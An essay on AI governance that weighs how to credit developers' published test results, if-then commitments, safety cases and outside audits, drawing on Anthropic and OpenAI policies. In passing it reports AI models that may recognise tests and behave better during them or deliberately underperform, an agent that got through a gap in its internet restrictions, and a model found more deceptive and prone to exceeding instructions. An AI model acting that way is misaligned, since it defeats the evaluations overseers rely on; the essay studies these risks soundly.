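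Disclosure can also be costly. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises older work showing that such costs lead senders below some level of quality to withhold what they know. For AI developers, disclosure could lead to lawsuits or give useful details to people who want to misuse a model. Whatever the causes, unravelling clearly hasn't happened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies both evaluated their models' risks before release and reported the results on release. It suggests liability as one reason companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities.

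Readers may be too trusting as well. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which senders revealed good information and withheld bad information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what a company left out.

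Results can still be useful, although these findings weaken the case for relying on voluntary disclosure. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants chose AI systems to help with tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Those who saw each system's accuracy score but not a second measure of its quality still avoided bad systems at high rates, and they made better decisions than those who saw neither. However, the experimenters supplied the scores, so participants didn't have to worry that a company had chosen the best of five scores.

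### Reporting every run

The natural reply to the best-of-five problem is to require developers to report every run. This does more than restore the original 87%. If the runs are independent, a developer that passes four times out of five has about a 99% chance of being careful, while one that passes once and fails four times has less than a 1% chance.

The duty would need a sensible definition of a run. Developers test unfinished versions of a model constantly, and a list of every score would make the important ones hard to find. Developers could register the tests that will support a release decision before they start, and then report every attempt at those tests. They should also report which version of the model each attempt used, so that they can't present a score from one version as evidence about another.

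*Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) models a sender who can delay disclosing evidence about a changing situation. When the evidence is dated, the sender reveals bad news only once it is too old to lower the receiver's opinion of the current situation. A developer could similarly wait to admit a poor result until after it has replaced the model, so a duty to report every run should have a deadline before the model's release.

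*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows that a seller will avoid testing its product only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller has to test and publish. When the law requires sellers to disclose whatever they find, buyers instead take silence to mean that the seller didn't test. In the worked example, a developer that doesn't know how careful it is can expect an average estimate of 60% whether it tests or not, and it saves money by not testing. A duty to report every run therefore needs to be paired with a duty to test. California's SB 53 has part of this weakness because it leaves the amount of testing to each developer's framework.

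Someone also has to check that the list of runs is complete. A developer that hides four failures from its readers could leave them off the list too, unless an employee speaks up or an outsider can inspect the company's logs. Even so, a duty to list every run would turn that omission from selective reporting into a false statement that a regulator could punish.

### Models that do not exist yet

A results-only rule has another weakness that better reporting can't fix. A company can report results only for models it has already built, but some precautions have to start much earlier. Protecting a model's weights from a well-funded state, for example, might take years of work on buildings, hardware and staff. If a plan for that work earns no credit, a company competing for ratings would do better to spend the money on another test of its current model. The rule also gives no credit for setting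 thresholds before the company knows which ones would be convenient.

Supporters of crediting only results can reply that much preparation produces results of its own. A company can already hire outsiders to attack its security, or rehearse shutting down a model and report how long it took. Crediting those exercises would reward companies for preparing without rewarding promises to prepare. It would probably also produce better plans, because rehearsals tend to expose steps that don't work. But a rehearsal can't show whether executives would halt a profitable model when a competitor was about to release one.

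## The case for crediting plans and commitments as well

Supporters of crediting commitments argue first that a results-only rule leaves out early preparation, which outsiders can influence most easily while it is still a plan. They add that a test score means little unless the developer said in advance what score would worry it, and that a published promise gives other people something to hold the company to. They also argue that waiting for proof can delay action on new dangers. The hardest objection to answer comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent these commitments and concluded in 2026 that the most drastic of them had put pressure on the tests.

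### Planning before the model exists

Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, and explained it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company first names a "tripwire" capability. In the main example, a model could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a better than 10% chance of success, if that person had a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. The company may release a model with this capability only if determined users would reliably fail to get such help from it, and may store the model only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that can't meet those conditions shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

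The promise is useful before any model reaches the tripwire. A company can estimate when that will happen and hire the people it needs in time, and its testers know what their tests have to detect. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can also accept the same rule, because those who expect it soon would get safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive would lose little beyond the cost of the tests.

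Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, offers some evidence from inside the company in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He credits Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, which screen prompts and answers for dangerous material, largely because the policy called for that protection. Other departments then had to run the classifiers in live products, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests and decide which customers could have exemptions. Karnofsky thinks teams with other priorities cooperated because the company had publicly set the goal.

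This is weak evidence of how much the policy achieved, because Karnofsky helped to carry it out and nobody can know what would have happened without it. His account is more believable because he is less pleased with the policy's effect on security. The policy drew effort towards protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, and he worries that Anthropic neglected many duller improvements. An early plan can commit a company to the wrong work, so a rater should check what a plan contains before giving it points.

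People who would credit only results can answer that Anthropic should have earned its credit in May 2025, when it activated the new safeguards. But part of the pressure to finish them came from the embarrassment of missing a standard the company had announced, and readers can embarrass a company over a promise only if they took some notice of it.

### A threshold fixed before the test

A score can't show that a model is dangerous until someone decides what score would be dangerous, and it matters when they decide. Suppose a model answers 64% of a set of virology questions correctly. Graduate students average 60%, specialists average 70%, and the best specialist scores 80%. A developer could defend any of these as its threshold. If it published the 60% threshold before the test, the model has crossed it and needs stronger safeguards. If it chooses afterwards, it can pick 70% and report the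 same accurate score as below the specialist average.

| Model's score | Threshold of 60%, published before the test | Threshold chosen after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Below | Below the graduate students' average of 60% |
| 64% | Above, so stronger safeguards are due | Below the specialists' average of 70% |
| 72% | Above, so stronger safeguards are due | Below the best specialist's 80% |

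A developer that chooses afterwards can say "below the threshold" whatever happens in these three cases, so the phrase tells a reader almost nothing.

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and much else. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one measure. If researchers record ten unrelated measures and report the best, the chance of an apparent benefit rises to about 22%. To prevent this, trial registries require researchers to name their main outcome publicly in advance.

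Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large heart-disease trials from before and after registration became standard. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements and were funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

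The comparison can't establish that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin say. All the later trials were registered in advance and none of the earlier ones were, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. For instance, ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the Institute became more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin did find evidence against one rival explanation, that later trials more often compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. The share using placebos rose only from 60% to 64%.

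A success rate of 8% also looks unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials across medicine, found that 33 (about 28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. The heart trials are reasonable evidence that researchers' freedom to choose outcomes can matter a lot, but a poor guide to how much registration would change results elsewhere.

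AI developers could also abuse an advance threshold by setting it just above the score they expect, which registration wouldn't reveal. A company usually has a rough idea of how its next model will perform because it has tested earlier versions. A threshold therefore deserves more credit if the company set it well before the test and explained why that level of ability would be dangerous.

Hindsight can make results look worse as well as better. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, lists conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive. The post argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, so companies should pause. But the conditions were chosen after models had shown what they could do, and nobody knows which ones careful people would have written in 2020. The only way to avoid the same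 doubt in 2030 is to write the conditions down now.

This argument supports credit for thresholds more clearly than credit for promised safeguards. A rating that otherwise counted only results could accept a score only if the developer had published its threshold first. This would credit the developer for stating in advance how to interpret the test, without assuming that it will act on the result.

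### Something to hold the company to

Besides exposing a large developer to a lawsuit in California, a published promise gives staff and outsiders more power over the company. Employees can object to a decision by pointing to a policy that their leaders approved. Karnofsky saw something similar after Anthropic published a report on its biological and chemical safeguards. When somebody proposed changing the safeguards, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

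Outsiders also use published policies to hold developers to their promises. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the company with its earlier promises as Anthropic prepared to launch Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse a change it made when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. A developer that had never published a policy would have escaped both criticisms. If it also got the same score as Anthropic for its promises, publishing a policy would expose a company to criticism without raising its score.

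How useful a promise is depends on its wording. The Future of Life Institute finds that frameworks have "weak teeth", because even the more complete ones sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

A company can also rewrite its promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter argues that nobody has really committed to a pause if they can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replies that changing the policy was far from easy, since he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and it took a year. A process that slow could keep executives from dropping a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient, but it wouldn't stop a company determined enough to work on the change for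 a year.

### Acting before there is proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments can demand so much evidence before acting that they never obtain it. Developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Past experience can also mislead people about an unprecedented danger. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty by calling for further research to postpone regulation.

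Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay rules about what developers may do with their systems, but they think it is a reason to hurry with rules about how developers work, because those rules produce evidence and cost little. Their 15 goals include written risk assessments, plans for reducing risk, and documents on security and shutdown procedures. Courts could then compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to avoid having the worst plan. Without a duty to produce these documents, companies have a reason to write less down, and Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice warning businesses about documents an opposing lawyer could use against them.

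One of their targets is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement by seventeen researchers. The researchers say that "highly committal" policy should have to meet a high standard of evidence. They fear that major legislation could do more harm than good if legislators don't clearly understand the risks it addresses. This worry is sensible for a ban on releasing certain models, for example, because a badly aimed ban could prevent useful work without making anyone safer.

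The two groups agree on more than their argument suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency, early warning systems and a "blueprint" that matches possible developments, such as a particular capability, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, pointed out that the blueprint closely resembles if-then commitments. The groups differ more over timing. Bommasani and colleagues want further study of what developers should disclose and to whom, while Casper and colleagues would require the documents now and consider the blueprint and its milestones too vague to prevent stalling. On disclosure, Casper and colleagues have the better case, because a government can easily drop a requirement for a document that proves unnecessary.

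Their argument applies only partly to the question of credit. They object to requiring proof of danger before a government acts, whereas a results-only rule requires proof of good work before a developer gets credit. A government could refuse to credit any promise and still regulate a danger that nobody has demonstrated. The argument does apply to new risks that nobody has a good test for. A developer can't report a result on those, so its plan may be the only sign of whether it takes them seriously. Even then, a law can require every company to publish a plan without treating a well-written one as evidence of safety.

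### When a promise puts pressure on a test

At Anthropic, Karnofsky encountered a problem that gets little attention in his 2024 paper. Under the company's old policy, people generally understood the higher capability thresholds to require security that could keep out state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. Anthropic's announcement of the new policy cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

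Anthropic might have had to stop its main business if it had declared that a model crossed one of those thresholds, while declaring that the model hadn't would have had no immediate downside. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

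Pressure of this kind matters most when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic's often was. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Two honest people could reach opposite conclusions from this evidence, and the company would have been happier to hear from the one whose conclusion let it carry on.

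This makes it awkward to credit promises and results together. A strict promise to pause gives a company a motive to test less thoroughly or read an unclear result generously, even though it looks like the best commitment the company could make. Rewarding the promise could therefore make the results less reliable. Karnofsky's account raises doubts about Anthropic's past tests, which makes it more credible than ordinary corporate praise, but it also helps to justify a rewrite that he led.

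GovAI largely accepts the reasoning and describes a related problem with the old policy's escape clause, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. Using the clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the total risk, even if that was untrue.

### Anthropic's roadmaps and risk reports

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped saying it would pause alone. Its announcement gave three reasons: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the highest safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve without others. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

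The old policy tried to use one set of thresholds to recommend safety measures for the whole industry, assess the company's risks and motivate its staff. Anthropic now does these separately, through recommendations for all developers, regular risk reports and a roadmap of goals it thinks it can reach by itself. The risk reports have no pass mark, so Anthropic can conclude that a risk is high without automatically triggering a pause. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier. He also expects realistic goals to motivate people better than goals that seem out of reach.

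Although the roadmap's goals aren't binding, outsiders can follow many of them because they have dates. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves their original wording and deadlines. On March 29, three days early, the company finished a report on how long it should keep customers' data, and it then decided against setting a follow-up goal. It moved one deadline for an experiment in extreme security from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more general security improvements. Its automated search for jailbreaks matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, a result much more informative than a statement that it had met the goal.

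Another of Anthropic's goals was to check its training and testing more systematically against the published "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should behave. According to its roadmap page, Anthropic (2026) retired the goal on October 19, eighteen days after the target date. It admitted challenging its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routine checks of a sample of training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. These may be good decisions, and Anthropic disclosed them, but nobody outside the company had to agree that the goal was no longer worth keeping.

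METR (2026), an outside organization, reviewed one part of the new system, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It published its review of the original text together with an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and recommended that readers use the original review. This makes it harder for a company to improve a report after criticism and then present it as if nobody had found a problem. However, the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

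Critics think Anthropic gave up too much. Zvi complains that the company now promises to make a good argument for releasing a model and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic says people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to abandon the if-then structure that some of them had based career decisions on. Karnofsky suspects there is some truth in this, though he has seen few specific examples. He says he always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically.

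He also doubts that any leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like the old one. If he is right, Anthropic removed little real protection in 2026, but people had been relying since 2023 on an implied promise that was never likely to be kept. The short training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is a partial counterexample, though it came after the company dropped the stricter promise.

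GovAI was critical at first and became more favourable on closer reading. It still thinks a pause would have warned the world more forcefully than a risk report from a company that admits to an unacceptable risk but releases the model anyway. On balance, it would rather a company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it won't keep. It also suggests promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. These would be easier to keep and would give testers much less reason to hope for a particular result.

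Anthropic could also have kept the promise to pause and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed the threshold. They would feel less of the pressure Karnofsky describes, because their own employer wouldn't have to stop work. Karnofsky thinks suitable judges would be hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the small world of AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the job, and government agencies are unlikely to want to publicly judge a single company.

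## The case for crediting a commitment only when evidence supports it

A middle position is to credit a promise only if the developer gives evidence that it can carry out the measure and that the measure would work. Where such evidence can't exist yet, a dated plan that outsiders can check may take its place. For example, a company that promises to pause training if a model reaches a certain level of biological capability would get some credit only after it had rehearsed the pause and published the tests that would trigger it. This rule still rewards early preparation, and a careless company can't satisfy it quickly.

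*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar rule for claims about AI in general. Anyone who makes a claim would have to support it with evidence, limit people's reliance on it to what the evidence supports, and give others an effective way to challenge and correct it. A documentation checklist wouldn't be enough, because it can't connect the evidence to the claim.

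### How a safety case works

Engineers already connect claims to evidence with a structured argument called a safety case. The format comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Britain, for example, began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, the arguments explain why the system meets them, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope defines where the case applies, such as to one version of a model in one product. For current models, the simplest argument is that they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

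*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that hold only under stated constraints. The promises in a safety case are usually promises to maintain those constraints. If a model is safe only while a filter is running, the case depends on the company continuing to run the filter.

### A small safety case about biological weapons

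Suppose a developer wants to show that its model doesn't give meaningful help with a biological weapon. (All the numbers here are invented.) It first has to define "meaningful", and chooses a rise of more than 5 percentage points in the share of novices who can complete a difficult laboratory task that resembles part of the real work. The claim covers one version of the model, as the public uses it.

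The developer first argues that the model lacks the ability. It recruits 200 novices, gives half of them the model with its safeguards switched off, and gives the other half only web search. With the model, 12 of 100 succeed, compared with 10 of 100 without it. The groups are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +11 percentage points. The trial can't rule out that the model doubles a novice's chance of success. With the same success rates, the developer would need about 835 people in each group to rule out a rise of more than 5 points.

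Few companies would run a trial that large for every model, so the developer also argues that a filter would block dangerous requests anyway.

| Step in the case | Kind of statement | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful help" is a rise of more than 5 points | Definition | A smaller rise that is still dangerous because many people try |
| Novices are the people who would gain most from the model | Assumption | Trained biologists gaining more |
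| Nobody can make the weapon without the skills the task measures | Assumption | A route that doesn't need those skills |
| The testers drew out the most the model can do | Assumption | Better prompts or extra training |
| 12 of 100 novices succeeded with the model, 10 of 100 without | Result | A larger trial with a different outcome |
| The filter blocked 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests | Result | Attackers who phrase their requests differently |
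| The filter covers every way of reaching the model | Result if someone has inspected the systems, otherwise an assumption | One unfiltered route |
| Staff will fix any new jailbreak within two days | Promise | Slow repairs |
| The company will repeat the tests before any upgrade | Promise | An untested upgrade |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Judgment | A stricter standard |

Only two of the ten steps are certain to be results, although the company could fairly advertise the whole case as based on evidence. If a reader is 90% sure of each of the three assumptions and of the filter's coverage, and these four are independent, the reader should be only about 66% sure that all four hold. The model might still be harmless if one of them failed, but this case would no longer be a good reason to think so.

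The promises can earn credit too. A company's promise to fix the next jailbreak within two days is believable if it can show that it fixed its last dozen that quickly, but should count for very little if it has never done so.

The step about the filter's coverage can fail, as a similar one did at Anthropic. The company's February 2026 risk report listed real-time classifiers among the protections on Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed that August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. That doesn't mean anyone got help with a weapon. But any argument that assumed the classifiers covered all use of the models had a false premise for those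 11 months, including when the February report came out.

### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to list and justify each assumption behind their evaluations. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI. They describe how an existing model is usually tested. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safer stand-ins for the dangerous ones), try to get the model to do them, and trigger a precaution if it succeeds. If the model fails the proxy tasks, the developer treats it as safe to release.

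That last inference depends on three assumptions. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm. Success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one, since otherwise a model could fail the proxy and still do the dangerous task. And the evaluators must have brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers with enough expert help may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. They see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own, which might find routes no human has considered or deliberately do badly on the tests.

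Forecasts about future models depend on more assumptions. Developers often look for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor appears early enough for a test to catch it before the dangerous ability emerges. If a company tests its models each time it doubles the computing power used in training, and both abilities emerge within the same doubling, the test will detect the precursor too late. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently predict how large the gap between the two abilities will be, or even whether there will be one.

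Barnett and Thiergart would have developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, and the justifications for them, where it is safe to do so, and have outside experts review them. They think companies should run the tests even if they can't justify the assumptions, but that nobody should then draw conclusions about a model beyond those specific tests. For high-risk systems, they say development shouldn't continue unless reviewers judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

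Since they also believe developers can't yet justify many of the assumptions, this last rule could immediately stop much of frontier development. Some readers will want that, but others can accept the duty to declare assumptions without the duty to halt. Declaring them would still be useful because, in the invented case, a reader who saw only the trial result might never think to ask about trained biologists.

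### What developers have published

Anthropic's risk reports are the clearest attempt to publish arguments in this form. The February 2026 report makes different arguments for known and novel weapons. Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, so for known weapons the company relied heavily on safeguards, including classifiers, vetting of customers exempt from them, and protection against theft of the model. It rated this risk "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, it relied on a judgment that the model couldn't yet help even well-resourced groups. The report's summary listed only one current precaution for novel weapons, continued monitoring of the model's abilities, and mentioned classifiers as a future possibility. The company rated this risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Doubts about its judgment of the model's abilities therefore matter more for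 novel weapons, because the summary lists far fewer other precautions against them.

In the August report's argument about misalignment, Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe harmful tendencies that affect their behaviour generally and that the company has missed. It supports this with four narrower claims, which it words more cautiously. In two of them, about its past experiments and its specific training methods, it says only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent, but they provide much less support if one mistake could undermine several of them, for instance if models recognise tests and behave better during them. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

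An argument set out this way can still be unsound. METR judged that the February section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and GovAI notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But in August the company did at least revise a conclusion in an unwelcome direction, raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low.

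OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good attempts. Safety cases would then begin earlier, before a model is finished, because training itself can be dangerous. Earlier that month, OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

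The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures in OpenAI's guidelines. Developers would track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that block further progress, and store records of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them. Live monitoring could pause a run automatically. The guidelines don't cover deployment, and they are mostly a list of good practices, while a safety case must argue that together these practices make the risk acceptable. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Zvi praises the list but doubts that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

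The company has since described some of this as current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announces that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and then to release. Under the middle position, a reader would want to see at least one of those safety cases before giving OpenAI much credit for them. OpenAI has also made some training depend on evidence. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment, though OpenAI judged that evidence itself.

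OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman now want a similar rule for the whole industry. They propose that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves enforcement open. It would measure ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious weakness, because a company could avoid having to demonstrate safeguards if the measure understated its model's ability.

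### Two legal models for promises

European consumer law applies something like the middle position to environmental promises. Directive 2024/825, which member states had to apply from September 27, 2026, covers claims such as "climate neutral by 2040". A company that makes such a claim to consumers needs clear, public and verifiable commitments, set out in a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and resources. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. A claim that doesn't meet all these requirements counts as misleading if it is likely to influence a purchase.

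The Directive doesn't cover AI safety, but its test would suit some AI promises. Under it, a developer that promised to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers by 2029 would have to publish interim targets and a budget, and an expert would report each year on whether it was on course. Publishing the full plan might help the hackers, so an AI version of the rule should probably let the expert see everything but make only the findings public.

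A promise to pause is harder to credit on evidence, because it has no date and depends on what a model turns out to be able to do. The developer could still set dates for preparations, such as finishing the threshold tests by March and rehearsing a shutdown by June. The expert could confirm both but couldn't verify that the executives would actually pause.

American securities law requires much less. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for listed companies' forecasts and plans. Investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over such a statement if the company labelled it as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could cause a different outcome. Even without warnings, investors have to prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

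For a promise to pause, a meaningful warning might be "we may continue if a competitor is about to release a similar model", while "AI development involves risks" would be too general. The safe harbour doesn't protect statements of present fact, so a company that falsely claimed to monitor all internal use couldn't rely on it. It also doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering, and it doesn't apply to lawsuits brought by the government, so it would be no defence if California sued a company for breaking its safety framework.

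Companies' warnings to investors also tend to contain little information. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their annual reports, and a separate study that found such discussions superficial, including those by Netflix and Salesforce. The paper also examines more than 7,800 filings in which companies announced significant events involving AI, and finds about two thirds of them overwhelmingly positive.

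The European rule is the better model for giving credit, because the American one does not require evidence that a company can do what it says. The American rule's warnings are still worth borrowing, because a developer that had to list the circumstances in which it would break a promise would give readers a much better idea of how much to rely on it.

### Cases written to justify a decision

The main objection to safety cases is that a company can decide to go ahead and write the case afterwards. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had led the work on a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who ran the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that the case was full of errors and omitted dangers it should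 have included. Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She also found little data on whether safety cases make systems safer.

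AI developers face the same temptation, since they may have spent a lot of money on the model by the time they write a case. In the invented biology case, a team under pressure could define "meaningful help" as a rise of 15 points instead of 5. The same trial results would then support release, because the upper limit of the confidence interval is about 11 points.

Fixing the definitions before the trial would prevent that trick. Leveson would have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe rather than safe, and start during design, while the findings can still change the product. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents called "risk cases", written mainly by people who know the system rather than by outside consultants. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, in which staff explain in advance how a plan might fail, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief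 scientist. Zvi would ideally also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that the decision isn't left to one level of management.

Some evidence suggests that developers don't always work backwards from the answer they want. Anthropic reported that drafting its pilot risk report in 2025, and working with reviewers on it, led the company to revise its threat models substantially and supported changes to how it trains models. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Both are companies' accounts of their own good behaviour, but cancelling a release sacrifices revenue, so a company is less likely to do it just to look careful.

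*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends independent assessment where the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or an institution's incentives threaten a credible review. All three conditions apply to a frontier developer's case about biological weapons. But an independent reviewer isn't necessarily careful. Haddon-Cave found that the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, had supported BAE's work without reading BAE's reports.

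## The case for crediting nothing that outsiders have not checked

An AI developer writes its own test results and promises, and it benefits when people believe them. The strictest position is therefore to give no credit to any statement until an outsider has checked it. On this view, asking for results instead of promises helps only a little, because the company still decides which tests to run and which scores to publish.

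In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for outside checks. They give two reasons why a developer's own evaluations fall short. The developer's staff may not fully understand the risks of a new system, and they may face pressure to narrow the tests or approve a model early to launch on time. The first problem affects even a company that never misleads anyone. Brundage and colleagues also worry that a market without outside checks rewards careless developers, who can make similar claims at lower cost.

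They don't go as far as the strictest position, since they also want developers to publish more and think outside assessments based on public information have some value. Many of them have an interest in the outcome because they work for organisations that assess AI companies or campaign for audits, such as METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

Even a rule that credits only checked statements needs a definition of a check. Under a very loose definition, the independent adviser's work on the Nimrod safety case would have counted as one.

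### Five ways to check a developer

| Method | What the checker can use | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public documents | Frameworks, system cards and risk reports | That a commitment exists, or that two statements conflict | Anything the company left out |
| Re-running tests through public access | The released model, with its safeguards on | How the public model behaves now | Internal models, and abilities that the safeguards hide |
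| Testing with privileged access | Unreleased models, models without safeguards, or internal systems | What a model can do, or whether a safeguard resists attack | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Reviewing a risk report | The unredacted report and some of the evidence behind it | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Evidence that nobody gave the reviewer |
| Auditing | Records, staff and systems | Whether the company did what it said | Well-hidden deception, and risks that the audit standard omits |

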